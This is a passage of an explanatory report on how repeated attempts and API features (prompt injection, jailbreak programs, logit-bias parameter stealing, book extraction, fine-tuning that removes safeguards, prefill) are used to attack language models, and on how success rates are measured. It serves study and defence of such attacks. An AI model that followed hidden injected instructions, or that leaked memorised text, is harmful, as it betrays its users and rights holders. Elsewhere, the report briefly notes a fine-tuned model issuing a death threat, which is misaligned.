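Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both quantities from an outside test of Beam, the company's first open-weight model, released in November 2026. Reflection AI hired Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, to attack Beam with an automated program that learns from the model's replies. The program had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. The direct requests included 50 scenarios on biological weapons, 50 on chemical weapons, 100 on cyberattacks, and 50 on disinformation and other harmful content.

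The first measure is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, and the second is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. Individual attempts rarely succeeded in any of these areas, but the program eventually got a harmful answer in most of the scenarios on cyberattacks, disinformation and other harmful content, and in fewer than half of those on biological and chemical weapons. As with OpenAI's test, the exact rates are only in a chart.

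The program spent many of its attempts on approaches that failed, which lowers the first measure. Reflection AI therefore uses that measure as a guide to how often attacks work, and the second to judge whether a determined attacker can succeed at all. Because the program also adapted as it went, the second measure can't be calculated from the first with the simple formula.

To count as a success, an answer on a biological or chemical weapon had to earn roughly 70% of the points on a detailed marking scheme, whereas Hughes and colleagues accepted any relevant information. A looser rule could only have raised Beam's success rates. An attacker could also make more than the 200 attempts tested, since anyone can download Beam and run it without a provider's rate limits.

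In Reflection AI's own tests, Beam either refused or steered the conversation towards something safe for 94.7% of clearly harmful requests. About half of the test conversations included attempts to get around the model's safety training. The company ran each conversation three times and averaged the results, rather than counting a request as a failure if any run failed. A rate of this kind can be high even for a model that an automated attacker can break in most scenarios.

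The 2026 figures can't be used to rank the models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety testing, argues that success rates for single attempts, repeated attempts and conversations over several turns measure different things. Converting them into one curve for a model would require the same attacks, judges and sampling rules throughout. The survey also recommends that testers fix the number of attempts in advance and report results for each attempt as well as the running total, so that nobody can pick the most flattering result afterwards.

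### Instructions hidden in what a model reads

Developers publish more precise figures for another kind of repeated attack. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. The instructions might tell the model to send the user's private data to the attacker. The user has asked for nothing harmful, and the attacker may not have an account with the provider, so a rate limit on accounts does little to restrict the number of attempts.

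Prompt injection tests measure whether a model follows instructions from the wrong source. Ignoring those instructions is a separate skill from refusing a harmful request, so a low attack success rate for prompt injection is no evidence of a low rate for direct requests.

The OpenAI system card includes results on 1,810 attacks that Gray Swan selected from public competitions held in 2026. The scenarios involved coding, using a computer and calling other software tools. Within 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This test ran with safeguards switched on, unlike the jailbreak tests in the same document. (That 8.5% also matches the share of cyberattack requests that Astra failed to refuse is a coincidence.)

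OpenAI's internal test of hidden instructions measured average resistance to single attempts. Astra resisted 99.79% of them, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. If attempts were independent and each had the same 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would need about 330 for a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. At its predecessor's rate, the attacker would need about 18.

Beam's results show how much the choice of attack matters. In Reflection AI's tests, a fixed hidden instruction planted in the material succeeded in 3.1% of 949 trials on one benchmark and 3.6% of 560 on another. Gray Swan's program, which wrote its own hidden instructions and could try up to 200 times, also succeeded on only a small share of attempts, but it succeeded at least once in most of its 85 scenarios. Gray Swan had trained the program against Anthropic's Claude models, so comparing Beam with them on this test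 could be misleading.

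## How reliable are the measured success rates, and can they be projected to larger numbers?

The success rates in the previous section all depend on how the answers were judged, and judges disagree. The test of Llama 2 7B in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* collected 100 answers to each unaltered request, and the success rate for these same answers took four different values depending on who or what judged them.

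| Judge | What it looks for | Requests with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | No phrase from a list of typical refusals | 100% |
| Small classifier | A high risk score for the answer that a scoring model picked out | 80% |
| Qwen3 30B, a language model with written criteria | No refusal, and a specific and convincing answer | 50% |
| One of the researchers | Personal judgement | about 42% |

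The keyword rule only shows that the model didn't refuse in one of the usual ways. Some answers that passed were incoherent text containing words from the request. The researchers call the 42% an informal observation because the reader applied no fixed criteria, but the reader's judgments agreed well with Qwen3's on the requests Qwen3 had counted as successes. If the true rate was near 42% or 50%, at least half of the keyword rule's successes were false.

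Repetition still raised the success rate under the stricter judge, from zero in the baseline test to 50%. The paper does not establish how much of this rise comes from rare compliance and how much from odd answers that happen to meet the judge's criteria.

### How small errors add up

A test with *k* attempts counts a request as a success if the judge flags any one of the *k* answers. Each harmless answer is therefore another chance for the judge to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags an entirely safe request is:

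$$P(\text{at least one false alarm in } k \text{ answers}) = 1-(1-f)^k$$

The formula for repeated attacks also gives the chance of at least one false success, with the judge's error rate in place of *p*. A judge that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless answers would do very well in an ordinary accuracy check, but it would flag about 10% of entirely safe requests at least once within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and practically all within 10,000. To keep that share below 5% over 10,000 attempts, a judge could wrongly flag no more than about one in 195,000 harmless answers.

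Missed harmful answers distort the measured success rate much less than false alarms do. If a judge misses a fifth of the harmful answers, the measured *p* is a fifth too low, and the measured curve takes 25% more attempts to reach the same height. When *p* is small, false alarms can far outnumber correct flags. Suppose a request has a true *p* of 0.1%, and the judge flags 80% of harmful answers and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 1.1% of all answers, more than ten times the true rate, and 93% of those flags will be wrong.

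Some widely used judges have had error rates far above 1%. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compared six of them with the majority verdict of three expert annotators, who agreed 95% of the time. A keyword rule wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless answers. If its errors were independent, it would have a 93% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless answers to the same request. A small trained classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks.

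Errors also cluster on particular requests. Biroli had two automated judges score the same 12 million answers from Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open-weight model. The first flagged 4.4% of the answers and the second flagged 0.3%, but only 0.12% were flagged by both. The first judge passed 60% of the answers that the second flagged, so the second was not simply applying a higher standard.

On the 20 hardest requests, the lenient judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of answers as harmful, and almost all of its flags were false alarms. If these errors were independent, a request that produced no harmful answers would still have a 76% chance of counting as a success after 100 attempts. The errors matter most on hard requests, which determine how the success rate grows once the easy ones have succeeded. Repeated false alarms on them make it look as if the model will eventually answer every request.

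In the experiment with 10,000 answers per request in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, the judge flagged none of Olmo 3 7B's 2.57 million answers to 257 of the 313 requests. It therefore can't have been wrongly flagging one in every 1,000 answers at random. Some of the 56 requests that did receive a flag could still be false successes, if the judge is prone to errors on those topics.

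A tester can remove most false alarms by having people read the flagged answers, as Hughes and colleagues did in their experiment with altered requests. This is practical because harmful answers are rare, so there are few flags to check. Adding a second automated judge helps less than it might seem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) compared several model judges answer by answer and found that their verdicts were only moderately correlated, and that even judges of the same style differed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that judges become less reliable on answers produced by jailbreaks, which are the answers these tests need them to assess. It warns that an attack can appear to improve just by generating many candidates, some of which the judge wrongly counts as successes.

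### Rankings that reverse

A flawed judge can also distort comparisons between attacks. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight published attacks on three open-weight models. An attack that relies on translation ranked first under the keyword rule, with a success rate of 96%, and last under Qwen3, with 2.7%. The researchers read the answers selected for one of the models, Vicuna 7B, and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

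A fiction-based attack had a success rate of 0% under the small classifier and 37% under Qwen3. The translation attack had a far higher success rate under the classifier than under Qwen3. Neither judge is consistently stricter, so no single correction factor would convert one judge's rates into the other's.

The ranking of two attacks also reversed when the number of allowed attempts changed. In the original test on Vicuna 7B, an attack that rewords requests could collect up to 25 answers per request and succeeded on 64% of requests. The fiction attack got one answer per request and succeeded on 32%. When the researchers allowed both attacks up to five answers per request, the rewording attack fell to 16% and the fiction attack rose to 66%. The second test also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal. The researchers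 ran each version only once and make no claim of statistical significance.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that problems like these undermine many published claims about which system is safer or which attack is stronger. Some comparisons use mismatched conditions, as when one attack gets a single attempt and another gets 25. Others use measurements with low validity, which poorly capture what they are supposed to measure, as when a keyword rule counts a translation as harmful help. Giving both attacks the same number of attempts fixes the mismatch but doesn't make the measurements more valid.

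### Projecting from a hundred attempts to a thousand

Tests with thousands of attempts per request are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate their results from smaller tests. The obvious method is to use the share of successful attempts for each request as its *p* in the formula for *k* attempts.

The simple method is inaccurate for hard requests. A request with a *p* of 0.2% has an 82% chance of producing no harmful answer in 100 attempts. The method would then set *p* to zero and predict that the request never succeeds, although it has an 86% chance of succeeding within 1,000 attempts. Across a collection with many hard requests, the projected success rate is much too low.

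Feng and colleagues' method, SABER, instead estimates how *p* varies across the whole collection. It counts the successes for each request and finds the Beta distribution that best fits all the counts. If several requests succeeded once or twice in 100 attempts, some of those with no successes probably have a small *p* as well, and the fitted distribution allows for them. The fit also gives the exponent α of the power law.

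Under that law, going from *n* attempts to *k* multiplies the share of unanswered requests by *n*/*k* to the power α. This gives a formula that starts from the measured rate at *n*:

$$\mathrm{ASR}@k \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}@n)\left(\frac{n}{k}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose a model answers 50% of harmful requests within 100 attempts, and α is 0.4. Increasing the number of attempts to 1,000 multiplies the unanswered share by 0.1 to the power 0.4, or about 0.4. That leaves about 20% of requests unanswered, so the projected success rate is about 80%.

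Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests, with three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. For each of the 12 combinations, they used 100 attempts per request to project the success rate at 1,000 attempts, then compared the projection with the measured rate. SABER's projections were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the simple method. In the GPT-4.1 mini combination that was hardest for both methods, the measured rate was 88.6%, while SABER's projection was 82.5% and the simple method's was 67.0%.

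The average error makes the method look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the measured rate was above 97% in half of the combinations, which leaves little room for a large error. Nine of the 12 projections were also too low, so SABER is likely to understate the risk slightly when used as a safety estimate.

The choice of judge affected the results more than the projection did. For the same attack and model, the success rates measured by the two judges at 1,000 attempts differed by about four percentage points on average and by almost ten in one case. A good projection estimates what the judge would have reported after more attempts, including the judge's mistakes. Biroli, who uses a different formula, found that it projected well to 10,000 attempts with either judge's verdicts, even though one judge had flagged about 15 times as many answers as the other.

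SABER's error also depends on how far it projects. The test covered a tenfold increase in attempts, a range over which a moderate error in α has little effect. In the example above, an α of 0.3 would give a success rate of 75% at 1,000 attempts, and an α of 0.5 would give 84%. At 100,000 attempts, those exponents would leave 6.3% and 1.6% of requests unanswered, a fourfold difference. If the exponent drifts upward as attempts increase, as Biroli found, a long projection from a small test will underestimate the success rate.

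Requests that never succeed cause the opposite error, because the formula assumes that every request has some chance of success and so always climbs towards 100%. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024), which used the same kind of curve for repeated attempts at coding and mathematics problems, added a factor that sets a ceiling below 100%. Feng and colleagues describe a similar extension. If a fifth of the requests in the example had a *p* of zero and the others followed an α of 0.4, the success rate at 1,000 attempts would be 68% instead of 80%, and it could never exceed 80% however many attempts were made.

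### Measuring a rare answer without waiting for it

Projection describes a whole collection of requests. A developer may want to know *p*, the chance of a harmful answer, for a single request, such as one about a dangerous weapon, where even a tiny chance matters. Ordinary sampling is slow and imprecise for this. If ten of 10,000 answers are harmful, the estimate is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

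The altered models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* are part of a standard statistical technique called importance sampling, which counts each harmful answer from the altered model at a discount that reflects how much rarer it is in the original. For *m* sampled answers, the estimate is:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *x_i* is an answer sampled from the altered model, *P* is the probability that the original model would write exactly that answer, and *Q* is the probability that the altered model would. The value of *h* is 1 if the judge labels the answer harmful and 0 if not.

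Suppose a request has a single possible harmful answer, which the original model writes once in 10,000 tries and the altered model once in ten. A thousand samples from the original would most likely contain no harmful answer, while a thousand from the altered model would contain about 100. Each of those 100 answers counts as one thousandth, because the original model writes the answer a thousand times less often, so the sum is 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the correct rate of one in 10,000.

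Real models have a vast number of possible harmful answers, each with its own ratio. The formula still applies, because a model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token. In the experiments, the method matched the estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for estimating how often models replied to harmless questions with flattery or invented facts, and it saved more samples when the behaviour was rarer.

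The estimate is reliable only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. Suppose the original has two kinds of rare harmful answer, and the alteration makes only one of them common. Most sets of samples will then contain none of the other kind, so the estimate will usually be too low. The formula is still correct on average because an occasional set does include an answer of that kind, which the formula weights very heavily.

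Importance sampling also requires access to the model's parameters, so developers can use it on their own models, but an outside tester can't use it through an ordinary API. The judge's mistakes also affect the estimate, because an answer wrongly flagged as harmful enters the sum with its full weight.

### One attacker or a million users

A provider also has to consider the total number of harmful answers its model gives to all users, which is a different calculation from one attacker's chance of success. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the expected number is one a day. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in a day is 63%, and the chance of two or more is 26%.

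The expected number of harmful answers and the chance of getting at least one are nearly equal only when both are small. If one request in a million produces a harmful answer, the expected number for 10,000 requests is 0.01 and the chance of at least one is just under 1%. For a billion requests, at least one harmful answer is practically certain and the expected number is 1,000, so the expected number is more useful for a large service.

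Ordinary traffic consists mostly of different requests that people send once, each with its own *p*. The chance of at least one harmful answer follows the same product formula as for an attacker who changes approach, with one factor per request.

Hard requests reduce the chance of a harmful answer less when many users send a variety of requests than when one attacker repeats a single request. In the earlier collection of ten requests, five have a *p* of 10% and five have a *p* of 0.1%. An attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 100 times has a 55% chance of getting a harmful answer. If 100 users each send a request chosen at random from the same ten, the chance that at least one user gets a harmful answer is over 99%. This chance is higher because about half of the users will send an easy request, while the attacker may have picked a hard one.

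For this reason, a power law fitted to repeated attacks doesn't describe how failures accumulate across a service. While every *p* is small, the expected number of failures depends only on the average *p* of the requests people send. Most of those requests are harmless, so a rate measured on a collection of harmful requests would overstate that average. But a low failure rate across all traffic doesn't protect against someone who keeps repeating the same request.

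### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

A provider can know its average *p* and still not anticipate a single request whose *p* is much higher. Tests before release may cover thousands of requests, while a popular model can receive billions a day, so testing has probably missed the most dangerous request that users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict how high that request's *p* will be.

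They estimate *p* for every request in a test set and convert it to a score, −log(−log *p*), which spreads out very small probabilities. They then plot each of the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that covers extremes such as record floods, suggests that these points will often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the riskiest request in ten thousand or a million.

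A straight line on this plot means that every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies the logarithm of the highest expected *p* by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is two thirds:

| Number of different requests | Highest *p* to expect |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |

A developer who tested 1,000 such requests once each would very probably see no harmful answer. The forecast would still be that 100,000 requests are likely to include one that produces a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, which an attacker using a program could exploit within minutes.

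To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 different requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of the requests to forecast the highest *p* among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecasts with the measured values. To save time, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

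Forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must therefore have missed by a factor of several thousand on average. A developer can't tell in advance whether a forecast will be one of these.

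In a smaller experiment closer to real misuse, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. The forecasts were much more accurate in this experiment, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude. They were also right 75% of the time about whether any request would work on more than half of attempts.

A forecast that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it gives a developer false confidence. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time, which suggests that their method leans towards caution. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* identifies a mathematical reason for this. The highest score in a small test set is, on average, rarer than the method assumes, so the fitted line tends to rise too steeply and make the forecast too high.

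But that lean can disappear when real users send a kind of request that the test set lacks. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later version of the same work, gives the example of a kind of harmful request that makes up one in 100 million requests. A test set of a million requests would probably contain none, while ten billion user requests would contain about 100. The ten highest scores in the test would all come from more common requests, so the line through them would give no information about the harmful kind.

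Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of Jones and colleagues' work, compares the forecasting method to measuring a lake's temperature near the surface and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also illustrates how the method could fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements taken above that layer don't reveal the drop.

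Schwarzer and Niekum then tried the method on real user messages to a chatbot that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. An offensive first word is a much milder failure than instructions for a weapon, so the size of the error may be different for more serious failures. Still, the result suggests that forecasts in the original experiment erred on the side of caution partly because of its test requests. A single model had written them all from the same instructions, so they were probably more alike than messages from real users.

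The random split in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* has a similar weakness. The paper used 30% of its reworded requests to forecast the highest *p* among the rest, and found that the forecasts were reliable. But the split put different rewordings of the same request on both sides, so it didn't test the forecasts on new kinds of requests.

More elaborate statistics can't solve this if common requests carry no information about rare ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test group and a larger group that represents real use, and adjust the model so that results on the small group predict the worst cases in the larger one. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 and about 60, and also lowered the worst-case risk.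 The largest language model they trained had 8 billion parameters. The training also needs examples of the rare inputs, so it offers no assurance about kinds of requests that nobody thought to include.

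## Which other features of programmatic access have been exploited?

Repeated sampling requires only the model's answers, but many APIs have offered more. Some reveal token probabilities, some let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and some let the caller write the first words of the model's reply. A program can also ask a model to continue a text hundreds of times in a row, which may reproduce long passages if the model has memorised that text. These capabilities all have ordinary uses, so restricting them also affects honest customers.

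### Token probabilities

Developers use token probabilities to measure a model's confidence in an answer, for example when it sorts emails into categories. A related setting, logit bias, raises or lowers the scores of chosen tokens before a token is sampled. It helps developers keep answers within a fixed format or steer a model without training it.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed that these two features together could reveal some of a model's own parameters, which companies keep secret. Their target was the final layer, which turns a list of internal values into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

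$$z = Wg$$

Here *g* is the list of *h* internal values, *z* is the list of *l* scores, and *W* is an *l* × *h* table of parameters. The number *h* is the model's width, which tends to grow with its total size. In large models it is typically several thousand, while a vocabulary can have 100,000 tokens. Every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *h* columns of *W*, so once someone has collected *h* independent lists, every further list is a combination of those. They can therefore find the width by counting the independent lists. The lists also determine *W*, except for a linear transformation that further requests cannot reveal.

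The researchers knew of no commercial API that returned complete lists of scores, but they could reconstruct the lists from a very large number of requests. They tried this on five of OpenAI's models, with the company's permission.

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width (dollars) | Cost of recovering the final layer (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | 1 | 4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | 2 | 12 |
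| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 2 | 12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | 200 | 2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | 800 | 8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. To protect the models, they recovered the final layer only for ada and babbage, and later deleted the data. Finding the width of a GPT-3.5 model took up to 40 million requests, or about four weeks at 1,000 requests a minute.

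The final layer is a small part of a model. In Llama 7B, it holds about 131 million parameters (a width of 4,096 times a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens), or 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the deeper layers and no immediate practical consequences of knowing the final one. They left open whether stealing parameters is a greater threat to developers than copying a model's abilities from its answers.

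OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before the paper came out, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues don't list each company's changes, but they discuss how possible defences would affect customers. Removing logit bias would stop the attack but also end the feature's legitimate uses. Adding random noise to the scores would make the model less useful. A cap on logit-bias requests for any one prompt would have to apply across all accounts, so the provider would need a shared record of customers' requests, which creates a privacy risk.

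A milder option is to reject requests that use both features at once. Customers can still use each feature separately, but the attack becomes about ten times as expensive. This is a good tradeoff for the provider if the secret is worth little to a thief, but the attack remains possible.

OpenAI's reference page still lists token probabilities as an option, though not necessarily for its newer models. Anthropic's equivalent page, *Create a Message*, lists neither token probabilities nor logit bias. Hiding the probabilities also makes outside safety testing harder, because it rules out shortcuts such as measuring the probability of a single harmful sentence, as Jones and colleagues did.

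### Memorised text

Language models memorise some of their training data, and long chains of requests to continue a text can extract it. Developers use the same kind of chain to write reports, stories and software.

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) extracted gigabytes of training data from open-weight models such as Pythia and Falcon. Extracting data from ChatGPT was harder because its chatbot training had changed how it responds. They found a way to make it stop responding like a chatbot, and it then produced training data 150 times as often. They concluded that safety training had not eliminated memorisation.

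The longest passage from ChatGPT was only a little over 4,000 characters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books. They tested four commercial models in August and September 2025 on thirteen books, eleven of which were still under copyright in the United States.

The researchers first gave a model the opening words of a book and checked whether it could roughly complete the passage. If it could, a program repeatedly asked the model to continue until the model refused or reached the end, or the program had made a fixed number of requests. The program supplied no further text from the book.

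To measure success, they counted the words in long passages that matched the book almost exactly and divided by the length of the book. A passage had to contain at least 100 matching words, with only small gaps, so that chance resemblances would not count. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second stage.

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Requests to continue | Cost (dollars) | Longest passage (words) |
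|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 480 | 119.97 | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 171 | 2.44 | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 52 | 8.16 | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 31 | 1.37 | 821 |

These are single runs with different settings for each model, so they are not a ranking of the models by risk. Harry Potter was an unusually successful case. Most experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book, and one of the thirteen books failed at the first stage on every model. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced more than 94% of four books, including *1984*, which is still under copyright in the United States. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that came from Grok 3 was about 3,700 words, so even a small share can be a lot of text.

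Ahmed and colleagues had no access to the training data, so they had to infer that the models had seen these books. They tested one more novel, published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended. As expected, no model could continue its opening. This result and the length of the matches make memorisation by far the most plausible explanation.

Repeated requests also helped start the extraction. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the opening of Harry Potter when first asked, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not. For those two, the researchers used the random rewording method of Hughes and colleagues, which succeeded after 258 attempts on Claude and 5,179 on GPT-4.1. The risk again grew with *k*, but here a single success could lead to a whole book instead of one harmful answer.

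Length was the other obstacle. The chance of an exact copy shrinks quickly as the text gets longer. If a model gets each token right with a probability of 99%, it has a 61% chance of copying 50 tokens without error, but only a 0.004% chance of copying 1,000. Asking for the text in pieces gets around the limit on the length of one answer. It doesn't improve the odds of a perfect copy, but a book is still recognisable with a few wrong words.

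GPT-4.1 always refused to continue at some point, which for Harry Potter was the end of the first chapter. Its refusals were inconsistent, and it sometimes answered a request it had earlier refused in identical form, so stopping there doesn't mean it had memorised only one chapter. Larsen found the same weakness in small models, whose responses were least stable when the request was for copyrighted text.

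Obtaining a novel this way cost 120 dollars, far more than buying a copy, so the results matter more as legal evidence. In two American copyright cases, judges found that training a model can be fair use, but noted that the plaintiffs had shown no compelling evidence of substantial copying in the models' outputs. A German court has ruled that both the memorised text inside a model and the text it produces can infringe copyright, but that decision was under appeal when the study came out.

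Ahmed and colleagues informed the four companies on 9 September 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the message. By late November, Anthropic had removed Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat application, though the researchers don't link this to their findings. When the 90-day waiting period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

Gemini's API sometimes stopped returning text and pointed to a page about the recitation of copyrighted material, but this protection didn't prevent the extraction. A stricter filter that blocked every long match with a known book would also block *Frankenstein*, which anyone may copy.

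The study will soon be difficult to repeat on the same models. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to some retired models, including Claude Opus 4.1, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*.

### Fine-tuning services

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. A customer uploads pairs of inputs and desired answers to a provider, which trains a private version of its model on them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) lists common uses, such as fixing the format of answers, improving specific reasoning skills and transferring a larger model's abilities to a cheaper one. Microsoft reported that hundreds of its customers had processed trillions of tokens with fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

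The weakness comes from the order of training. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) explains that a provider first trains its model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which is expensive. The customer's training comes afterwards, and the provider doesn't repeat the safety training. The provider assumes the refusals will survive, but the customer's training changes the parameters that produce them.

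Fine-tuning can raise the *p* in the earlier formulas for many requests at once, so an attacker who succeeds at it may no longer need thousands of attempts. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that fine-tuning could remove safeguards from the strongest models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then offered for it, despite the companies' moderation systems.

Customers can also weaken a model's safety by accident. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained GPT-4o mini on Dolly, a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The resulting model still refused many harmful requests, but some of its other answers were much worse, which a test that only counts refusals would have missed. One answer was a death threat against a user who might vote, which the original model had not produced.

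Providers first run classifiers over the uploaded training examples and reject a dataset if they find too much harmful content. *Fine-Tuning Jailbreaks under Highly Constrained Black-Box Settings* (2025) reports that OpenAI was stricter and rejected the whole job if a single example was flagged. OpenAI also audited the finished model for safety.

A rule that rejects a whole dataset if any example is flagged can block honest customers with large datasets, because each example adds another chance of a false alarm. If a classifier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging each harmless example, independently of the others, a customer with 10,000 harmless examples has a 63% chance of being rejected.

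Even a perfect classifier for harmful text would miss some fine-tuning data that weakens a model's refusals. In a test reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), training on entirely harmless examples greatly reduced refusals in small models with safety training. Auditing the finished model is therefore the more important check, because it tests the effects of the training.

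OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. Since 7 May 2026, it has been closed to organisations that had never used it, and since 2 July, also to those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027, the remaining customers won't be able to train new models.

Existing fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires their base models, which for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will happen on 14 January 2027. A customer who trains one of these at the last moment will have little more than a week of ordinary access. OpenAI's timeline gives no reason for the closure, so it can't be counted as a response to the safety research. One developer guessed in *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, a thread on the company's forum, that the aim was to save money.

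The loss is considerable for some customers. In another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a developer asked whether the money and computing time spent on a fine-tuned model would be wasted. Microsoft planned to give more time to those who had become its fine-tuning customers by the end of March 2026. They could keep training GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini until at least the end of September 2026, and Microsoft would run the finished models until 31 March 2027.

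Closing a hosted fine-tuning service protects the provider's own models, but attackers can still fine-tune open-weight models, where they face no screening. Outside researchers can also use open-weight models, but they lose a way to study how further training changes OpenAI's commercial models.

### Prefilled answers

A prefill is the start of a reply that the caller writes and the model continues. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, an older guide for developers, recommends prefills for skipping introductory remarks, keeping a character consistent in role play and producing fixed formats such as JSON. If a developer supplies the opening bracket of a JSON record, the model is much less likely to begin with a friendly sentence that breaks the program reading the output.

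The feature can also weaken refusals, because a model is less likely to refuse after an opening that already sounds cooperative.

Anthropic dropped prefill with its Claude 4.6 models in early 2026. Later models, including Claude Fable 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, return an error if a request ends with a partial answer, while older ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5 still accept prefills. The one exception is that if a model refuses partway through an answer, the customer can pass the unfinished text to another eligible model, even one that normally rejects prefills.

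Anthropic announced these errors in its release notes but didn't explain them there. Safety may be one motive. There may also be a technical one, because prefill never worked with extended thinking, in which a model reasons before it answers, and customers can't turn thinking off on Fable 5. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a related restriction, on editing earlier parts of a conversation, as a measure against unauthorised distillation.

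The removal of prefilling in Claude 4.6 broke existing software. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, ProAndMax complained that there was no transition period and published a tool to work around the change. The software company Agno reported in *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) that it had to update its product because some conversations with the new models failed, sometimes without an error message.

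Anthropic recommends replacing prefill with structured outputs, a feature that makes answers fit a format the developer specifies. Structured outputs cover the most common technical use of prefill and give the caller less control over what the model says. Developers who used prefill to produce JSON therefore lose little from the restriction once they have rewritten their code, but structured outputs are less useful to those who used prefill to set a character's tone.

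Researchers also used prefill to put a model into the same situation as in an earlier experiment. When Anthropic's researchers tried to repeat part of a published experiment while testing Claude Opus 4.6, the API no longer accepted the prefilled text, so they moved it into the user's message. The new prompt was similar, but the test was no longer the same. Outside researchers face the same difficulty when they compare newer Claude models with older ones.

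## What automated abuse has been documented, and where does the access come from?

Most criminals in published incident reports sent ordinary requests through their own or stolen accounts, using software to send far more than a person could type. They rarely needed special API features such as token probabilities or fine-tuning. Spammers and fraudsters used the automation to write a different text for each target, malware used it to choose the next command on an infected computer, and intruders used it to do work that once took a team.

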